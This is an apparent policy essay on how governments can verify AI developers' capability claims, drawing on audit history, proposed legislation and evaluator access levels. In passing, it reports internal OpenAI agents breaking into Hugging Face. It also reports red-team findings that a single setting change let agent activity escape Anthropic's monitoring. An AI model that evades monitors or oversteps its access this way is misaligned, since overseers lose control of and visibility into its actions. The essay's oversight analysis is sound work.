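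Governments should not leave the criteria unpublished, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, because a panel that writes its test after seeing the model can make the test as easy or as hard as it likes. Nor should the developer decide when the panel meets. The published terms gave the panel a role only once OpenAI had declared AGI. That protected Microsoft against an exaggerated claim, but it would not help a regulator worried about a dangerous ability that the developer prefers not to announce. The agreement also made too much depend on the term "AGI". OpenAI had written in March 2025 that the first AGI was just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Governments would do better to tie each benefit they give a developer to the specific ability that would justify it.

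### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers who have to show that a reactor or a railway signal is safe often set out their case as claims, arguments and evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) brought this method into AI governance and examined how developers could make claims that outsiders can verify. A claim is a statement about a system, such as "this model can do a week of research without help". Evidence is something a checker can inspect, such as test logs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and a developer with impressive evidence can easily leave it out.

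An official starts by splitting the claim until each piece has a result that would refute it. If a developer says that its model does most of its AI research and will therefore speed up progress, it is making at least four smaller claims:

- The model completes research tasks without help. This is false if the model fails most of the tasks that outsiders pick for it.
- Those tasks make up most of the work. Staff records would refute this if researchers spend most of their hours on something else, such as deciding which experiments deserve computing time.
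- Research goes faster as a result. It does not if the developer's models are improving at the same rate as before.
- The model caused the acceleration. This is doubtful if the developer also doubled its supply of chips over the same period.

A developer can be right about the first two and wrong about how much they matter. If agents (models that carry out tasks with many steps) instantly did a share *p* of the work, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half the work would therefore only double the speed, and a tenfold acceleration would require automating 90 per cent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly argues that the tasks hardest to automate become the bottlenecks, and that computing power may become one too. The formula is only a rough guide, because cheap agents also let researchers run experiments they would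 not have bothered with before.

The last step is to list the assumptions behind the tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and defend these assumptions. Examples include the assumptions that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real activity and that the testers got the model's best performance out of it. They conclude that developers cannot yet justify many such assumptions well.

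They were writing about developers who say that a model is safe. When a developer says that its model is strong, elicitation matters less, because poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The assumption about stand-ins matters more. A developer may cite its model's success at repairing software as evidence that the model can do research, which assumes that research is mostly like repairing software. Once the developer has written that assumption down, an official can ask a few researchers whether they agree with it.

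### Which claims are cheap to check

Officials can save a lot of effort by starting with the parts of the claim that are easiest to check. A mathematical proof is one of these if it is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The author has to spell out every definition and step, and a small program then checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. Anyone can download the file and run the check, often within minutes, without the developer's help. An expert in the field still has to read the theorem's statement to make sure it is the conjecture the developer claims to have proved and not an easier one. The expert should also make sure the author hasn't simply assumed the hard part, which they can do by having Lean list the proof's assumptions.

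On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lean would reject a step with a wrong sign, which a mathematician can easily miss in a long manuscript.

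A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a theorem, but a developer that asks for special treatment is usually making a claim about its model. If the model has solved 20 open problems, officials also need to know whether it tried 25 or 2,000, how much computing it used, and whether mathematicians gave it hints. They have to get those facts from the developer's records. A proof checker also can't establish whether a model that proves theorems will speed up medicine or engineering, which has to be argued separately.

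Working software is nearly as easy to check. In a test called MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild a program it can run but whose source code it can't see. A checker can give the original and the copy the same inputs and compare the outputs. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the company's model Opus 4.7 completed one such task in 14 hours for $251 of computing. The evaluator METR and the research group Epoch AI believe the task would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the model therefore cost between 37 cents and about $3 for each hour of human work it replaced. Comparing outputs shows whether the copy works, but the claim about its economic value depends on an estimate of human time whose upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

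Success rates take more effort to check, because the checker needs access to the model and a fair set of tasks. Claims about research speed are harder still, since nobody can observe the same company over the same months without its models. An economic effect may take years to appear in national statistics, and economists may then disagree about the cause.

If checking a claim would take too many resources, officials can look for one that is easier to check and must be true if the larger claim is. For example, a model that can automate AI research should at least be able to reinvent a training method that people have recently found. Epoch AI tested roughly this in October 2026. Failure is strong evidence against the larger claim, but much of that claim remains untested even if the model succeeds.

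### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached the first goal. At the same time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

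OpenAI defines an automated research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. "Can" might mean that it succeeds once or nearly always, and "under human direction" might mean a single instruction or constant correction. OpenAI published this definition in the same report in which it declared the goal met, so an official should ask whether the same wording existed when Altman set the goal.

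Much of the evidence in that report concerned activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its indicators were easy to gather but hard to interpret.

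OpenAI's success rates bear more directly on the claim. In November OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimated rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents.

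A change in the mix of tasks could greatly affect the overall success rate. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If a pool contained only these two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 10 to 40 per cent of it, the overall rate would rise from 30 to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI reasonably concludes that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain the rise.

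Scoring choices can also change the result. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 30 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 35 are uncertain, the success rate is 46 per cent when the uncertain tasks are excluded and 30 per cent when they count as failures. Human help can also raise the success rate. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If a system succeeded at 60 per cent of such tasks with that much help, it completed fewer than 30 per cent alone.

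Even a perfect measurement of these rates would not establish the September claim, because the definition includes tasks that take days. Officials could ask OpenAI to replace it with a narrower statement: a named version of its model will complete at least as large a share of research tasks as human interns do. OpenAI's definition does not mention human interns, but the name invites the comparison, and without one nobody can say whether 46 per cent is good. If interns finish half of such tasks unaided, 46 per cent is close to their level, but if they finish nine in ten it is poor. The rest of the specification might look like this:

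| Element | OpenAI's published version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Task pool | Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Well-defined tasks that researchers plan for February 2027, including those they would normally keep for themselves: 100 of two to four hours and 100 of two to three days |
| Who picks the tasks | OpenAI's researchers | An outside evaluator, by lottery from the full list |
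| Human help | Allowed in September's success rates, excluded from November's | A written brief at the start and nothing afterwards |
| Cost limit | None | $300 for a short task and $2,000 for a long one, at list prices, including failed attempts |
| Success rule | An AI classifier's judgement in September, without uncertain cases | Two researchers accept the work against criteria from the brief, without knowing who did it; uncertain cases count as failures |
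| Comparison group | Agents' own earlier results | Human interns with the same tasks, briefs and tools |
| Date | Agents in use in October | One model version, unchanged throughout, with results by 31 March 2027 |

The task pool consists of future work because a model might find the answers to old tasks in OpenAI's own files. The evaluator can check that a task is well defined by asking a researcher to write its success criteria in advance, and leave it out if the researcher cannot. Researchers would also estimate how long each task should take, and the interns' actual times would show how accurate those estimates were.

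The cost limits are what a person paid $100 an hour would earn for about 3 hours and 20 hours of work. Without a limit, OpenAI could run an agent hundreds of times and submit the best attempt. That might be worthwhile for a great discovery, but not for an intern's routine work. DARPA, the American defence research agency, similarly defines a useful quantum computer as one whose results are worth more than they cost.

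The interns would need about 2,300 hours for all 200 tasks, or nearly six weeks for ten people. That would be expensive for a newspaper, but it is a small cost for a government considering a loan guarantee of hundreds of millions of dollars. The test would still be fairly imprecise. If the model completes 46 of 100 tasks, and they are a fair sample, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 56 per cent. If the interns complete 60 of the long tasks and the model completes 20, the claim is false, but if the interns complete 50 and the model 46, the difference is too small to settle the question. Four times as many tasks would halve the uncertainty. Officials should decide before the test what they will do about a close result, because afterwards each side will favour the interpretation that helps it.

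OpenAI might reasonably object that real interns ask questions, so a ban on help is unfair to both groups. The evaluator could allow agents and interns three questions each per task. A developer may have good reasons to change other terms, but it should argue for those changes before the test.

There is still time to do this for OpenAI's next goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki said in 2025 that they hope to reach it by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when they do. An agency that expects a request for money or an exemption based on that researcher can ask for the definition now, before either side knows the test result.

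## Choosing and paying the people who check

The person who runs a well-designed test can still spoil it by picking easy tasks, overlooking a failed run or softening the report. Governments have four main options for who does the checking, which differ in how much control the developer keeps over the checker.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who owns the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
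| Government staff | The agency | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | The agency or its minister | The government |
| Auditor the developer hires | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless a law or contract says otherwise |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from a list of licensees | The developer | The developer can switch; the government can revoke the licence | Shared: the verifier reports to both |
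| Nonprofit the developer admits | Both, by agreement | Mostly donors | The developer can end its access | The nonprofit, within limits on confidential material |

Ownership of the findings matters as much as pay. Suppose a model lacks the claimed ability, but one honest audit in five would wrongly find it. A developer that hires three auditors and owns all three reports has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one that supports its claim, and it can withhold any that don't from the ministry.

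Government staff are the most independent of the developer, but they are still subject to political pressure. A minister who has promised the country an AI champion can press them much as a client can press an auditor. Government staff also need skills that developers pay a lot for. Even OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI, the federal testing centre, in a June blueprint described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

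### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how selection and pay affect auditors' honesty comes from factory audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested what happened when plants no longer hired their own auditors.

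The old system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

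The researchers divided 473 plants at random. In the control group, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
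- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some plants in the control group. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants there as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits, compared with roughly 5 per cent where the lottery had assigned the auditor.

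About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Plants near the limit changed little, so the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

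Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. These firms reported more honestly on the plants they were assigned by lottery than on the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group for that step alone. The changes probably also depend on one another. A lottery does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, and even a generous fee won't prevent bribes if nobody repeats the measurements.

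A government could copy most of this for AI. It could charge every developer that requests special treatment a fixed fee, draw the evaluator by lottery, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without announcing which. An evaluator who falsified ten results would have about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them was retested.

Paying for accuracy is harder to apply to AI evaluations than to pollution audits. Two honest engineers should get much the same reading from the same chimney, but a model's score depends on elicitation, meaning how the evaluator gets the model to do the work. An evaluator who found a better method would get a different score from the team checking the result, and would lose money despite being right. The second team should therefore use the first team's logs to rerun its exact procedure, and the government should pay for results that others can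 reproduce.

AI also has few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but if a lottery chose among only three or four AI evaluators, a developer could try to befriend all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists rapid growth in the number of capable auditors, and credible oversight of them, among the conditions for AI auditing to work.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the AI proposal closest to Gujarat's central pool. Each leading company would pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million, into a fund that would select and pay the assessors, who would rotate after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would provide the first money. A company could presumably stop contributing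 to a voluntary fund after a bad report, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

### Enron, Boeing and the bank examiners

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other services. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards, following complaints from Enron, Andersen reassigned a partner who had objected to the company's accounting. In November Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. By then Andersen employees had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies the next year.

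Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures are being audited, to hire, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor. It bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and fines them. A levy on public companies funds the board.

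Companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not make companies change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour of it. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. That figure overstates the problem, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, but it suggests that oversight has not made audits reliable. The choice of audits to back-check also has to stay secret. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after its staff obtained lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and revised some of the work before the inspections.

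In aviation, by contrast, the regulator delegates checks to the manufacturer's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. From 2009, a unit of Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, approved much of the work on the FAA's behalf. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that if Boeing discovered a structural problem in testing, it would not be the only one deciding whether the plane could fly. Under this arrangement, that is only formally true.

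While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and later made it more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the increase in power, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the approval unit employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure. Two MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after the software repeatedly forced their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

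A law of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves each member of such units, and manufacturers may not interfere with them and must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to flight-control software. The disclosure requirement is probably the most useful of these changes for AI. Developers modify their models constantly, so an agency that grants an exemption based on one version needs the developer to report later changes without being asked.

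At the largest American banks, federal examiners work on site all year. Their agency selects and pays them, partly from mandatory bank fees, and a bank cannot dismiss them. The agency legally owns their findings, including the copies in the bank's files. This arrangement probably gives the examiners as much independence as people who work inside a company every day can get.

The remaining danger is that the examiner wants to work for the bank. In 2002 the lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington left his agency to join Riggs. Senate investigators reported in 2004 that he had advised against formal action over the bank's weak money-laundering controls. Congress then required senior examiners to wait a year after leaving their agency before taking a job at a bank they had examined. AI evaluators face a stronger temptation, since developers can offer them shares as well as a salary. Koivula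 and Tlaie also warn about assessors who come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell.

Independent examiners also have to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

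### Licensed verifiers in Congress and the states

The main legislative proposals of 2026 rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check developers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains the basic model. The government sets the outcomes it wants, licensed verifiers compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain a trusted mark and legal clarity. Fathom, a nonprofit whose chief executive is Freedman, promotes the idea and says it takes no corporate donations. Ball (2025) proposed a version that would protect participating developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

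The idea reached Congress on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), covered subjects from research funding to the cooling of data centres. It would also have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July the two introduced a more focused successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

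The bill would create two kinds of check. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to determine whether they had followed their own safety plan. The developer and the auditor could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough.

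The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad report. The developer would publish a redacted version, and the Under Secretary could see the full report and review disputed redactions. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Using that power on a random sample would amount to the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill does not require regular extra assessments.

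King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill's flexibility in licensing verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though still open to improvement, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. OpenAI also supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support concedes little, since it would choose its own verifier. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification.

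The bill also defines an acceptable level of risk as one that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh, so a developer that exaggerates what its model will do for medicine or the economy would make the same danger look more acceptable. The verifier would have to examine the promised benefits as well as the risks, but the bill does not require it to have expertise in forecasting benefits.

None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. If the FRONTIER Act passed before then, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest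 developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier, so they might not need one until the summer of 2028.

The states have not made much more progress. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it. Virginia has told a commission to study the model, and a California bill that would have given certified developers protection from liability failed.

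Officials considering a request for special treatment do not need to wait for any of these laws. Because the developer is asking for a favour, an agency can use its existing powers to require, as a condition of the application, that the agency chooses the evaluator, the fee is fixed and the agency owns the report.

### The insurance alternative

Weil's main objection to the verifier model is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and developers can look for the most lenient one. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the firms whose securities they rated.

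Fathom points out that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. Weil answers that a government able to catch lenient verifiers would have little need to outsource the work. This overstates the problem, because a government could catch them by repeating a fifth of the tests, which takes far fewer people than running all of them. But the threat of losing a licence is weak without such repeats. Auditors in Gujarat could also lose their certification, and they still filed false reports until someone checked their readings.

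Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. An insurer that underestimated a model's risks would have to pay the claims, so it would have a reason to get the assessment right, whether it used its own specialists or hired an evaluator. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know how dangerous electrical equipment was.

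The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, most firms might refuse the work because one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence and reputation.

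Insurance has the same problem with the largest losses. Weil acknowledges that once damage exceeds what an insurer can pay, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of extreme risks. It is also uncertain whether insurers would make AI safer. A contributor to the Institute for Law & AI, who works for an AI insurance start-up, leaves open whether insurers would spread good practice or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield their clients.

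Insurance would mainly help a government guard against understated capabilities. An insurer loses money if a model turns out to be better at hacking than the developer admitted, but not if taxpayers have guaranteed a loan based on the developer's claims and the model falls short of them. To protect against exaggeration, the government would need someone who loses money when the capability fails to appear. If it guaranteed only 70 per cent of a $500 million loan, private lenders would have up to $150 million at risk and a good reason to examine the claim themselves. An antitrust exemption involves no lender, so the government would still have to rely on evaluators in that case.

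### Whether METR is independent enough

For now, much of the outside evidence about the most capable models comes from nonprofits to which developers choose to give access. The most prominent, METR, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since at least 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and it also works with OpenAI. Critics consider METR too close to Anthropic and too small to be a real check.

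METR's closeness to Anthropic would still be a concern even if no money changed hands. Anthropic decides whether METR gets access, and METR's influence depends partly on that access. The two also recruit from the same small community of AI safety researchers, many of whom expect AI to advance quickly and dangerously. That shared outlook could make METR too ready to believe a strong claim, even if it is willing to criticise Anthropic.

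In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research had accelerated. This is evidence that METR doesn't just tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. But faster progress also strengthens Amodei's case for a coordinated slowdown and an antitrust waiver, so officials considering that waiver shouldn't treat the finding as one against Anthropic's interest.

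METR's small size limits what its approval can show. In a project published in October 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents (METR). They found several new weaknesses, but six person-weeks of work could not have shown that the system had none. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and wrote that nobody should consider those models audited. METR's recent reviews at Anthropic are more substantial, but Anthropic still writes the risk report and METR responds to sections of it.

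Governments still have good reasons to use METR. It has experience that few agencies can match, and it shows readers how its opinions change. When METR (2026) revised its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it published both versions, with an appendix on the differences. A developer that hired its own auditor could have kept the first version private.

A somewhat lenient evaluator can still be useful, especially when it rejects a claim. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers' claims are true, and that an evaluator confirms 90 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. It will confirm 18 true claims and 24 false ones, so a confirmed claim has only a 43 per cent chance of being true. It will reject 56 false claims and only 2 true ones, so a rejected claim has about a 3 per cent chance of being true. Officials could therefore refuse a loan guarantee because of a rejection,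 but should not grant one on the basis of a confirmation alone.

If a second evaluator with the same error rates also confirmed the claim, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, the probability would rise to 69 per cent. A second evaluator from the same circle would add much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes. An agency that uses METR should therefore pay for a second opinion from people with a different background, such as university statisticians or a commercial security firm, and let them choose some of the tests.

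## Getting access to models, records and staff

Even an independent evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shares only part of the evidence. An evaluator with only customer access to a model can't tell whether it solved a hard problem on its first attempt or its thousandth, but the test records usually show this. Officials therefore have to work out what access a claim requires before they agree terms with the developer.

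### What each kind of access can expose

The public product is the easiest to access. Anyone can buy an account, so several evaluators can repeat the same test without asking the developer. These tests can expose false claims about the product. If a developer says that its model reviews contracts as well as a lawyer does, and three universities find serious errors in a third of its reviews, the claim is false. But many transformative claims concern models that the developer hasn't released. Public products also have filters that block some requests, so when one fails a hacking test, the filters may be the reason.

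Evaluators usually reach a pre-release model through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the developer's computers. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. API access can expose false claims about a model that the public cannot use, but evaluators see only the answers, not how the developer's computers produced them. For example, a model might solve a type of problem 30 per cent of the time. If the developer can recognise a correct solution, it could secretly run the model five times for each request and return the best result, raising the success rate to 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). Evaluators also have to trust that the API connects them to the model the claim is about.

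Tests of a finished model also reveal little about how the developer uses its models internally. In July 2026, internal OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

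A developer can also supply a version of its model without safeguards, which answers dangerous requests instead of refusing them. Evaluators need this version when a developer says its model is harmless, since refusals can hide a strong ability. They also need it when a developer claims a dangerous ability, because nobody can measure how well a model attacks networks if it refuses to try. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, have both tested such versions. These tests do not show whether ordinary users can use the ability, so evaluators must also test the protected version to check a claim that the safeguards work.

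Permission to train the model further mainly helps evaluators check claims that the model lacks an ability. If a model fails a set of chemistry tasks but does well after brief training on fifty similar ones, it probably had most of the ability already. Longer training may teach it something new, so a good result then shows what a thief or a customer could train the model to do, but not what it could do before. Further training does little to expose exaggerated claims because it usually raises the score.

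Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The full text can show that a model drew on a published solution, looked for a flaw in the scoring program or identified the task as a possible test, but it can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Logs of the developer's own use can expose other exaggerations, because they show how often the models fail at ordinary work and how often people step in. Evaluators can read a random sample of these logs. If staff secretly helped in 5 per cent of runs, a random sample of 60 runs has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one where they did.

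The sample is only useful if the evaluator draws it and the logs are complete. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting was enough to relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors no longer covered it. Anyone who counted agents' work from those monitors could have missed some of it. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

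Internal results can expose cherry-picking. If a developer reports 3 successful tests but ran 30, its own records may be the only place to find the other 27. Computing records show the full cost of a success. If a developer says its model solved 20 research problems for $500 each, but the project used $400,000 of computing in total, each solution cost $20,000 once failed attempts are included. These records also help show whether a developer's research sped up because its AI improved or because it bought more chips. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that tracking computing power well is technically difficult. A developer could also leave a project out of its records, so evaluators should compare them with cloud and electricity bills, which are harder to alter.

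Private interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. A developer may report that agents finish half their tasks unaided, while an engineer explains that her team spends every morning repairing the results. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But employees may own shares or censor themselves, and an engineer's sincere belief in an imminent breakthrough is weak evidence for one. Interviews are probably most useful for learning which records to request.

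Officials who suspect a developer of exaggerating should ask early for records and staff interviews, because the developer has probably already shown them the model at its best. If they suspect the developer of understating an ability, they more urgently need access to a version of the model without safeguards, as well as permission to train it.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, combines different kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level gives outsiders more reason to trust an audit's conclusion. The levels are meant for claims about safety and security, but evaluators of capability claims face much the same limits.

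| Level | Duration and typical access | What it can expose | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; several model versions through an API, reasoning records, filters on or off, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
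| AAL-2, moderate | Months; safeguards removed, samples of logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
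| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspection of training data, weights and hardware, with surprise visits | Deliberate deception, as far as the equipment can detect it | Entirely new methods of evasion; hardware compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

The contributors call these cost estimates very uncertain. They thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

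A request for special treatment needs an assessment at AAL-2 or higher. At AAL-1, evaluators take the developer's statements largely at face value, which is hard to justify when the developer gains from being believed. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the developer's tests and can catch cherry-picking, which lets a developer exaggerate without lying. The cost is small compared with what developers ask for. A $1 million assessment would be half a per cent of a $200 million loan guarantee.

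AAL-2 still assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving the evaluators. If AAL-3 cost $4 million more and a false claim would waste $200 million, the extra checks would pay for themselves if they prevented that loss in more than one case in 50. Officials should want AAL-3 for the largest and longest-lasting benefits, but they may not be able to get it yet. In the meantime, they can add parts of it to an AAL-2 review, such as the right to examine anything in the company that bears on the claim, and make the benefit expire early. AAL-4 is hardly justified for a loan guarantee. It suits purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side has to assume that the other may cheat.

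### What governments can request and what they can demand

Governments get most of their access to American developers' models through the developers' voluntary cooperation. In August 2024 the predecessor of CAISI, the US testing centre, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. Neither body has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

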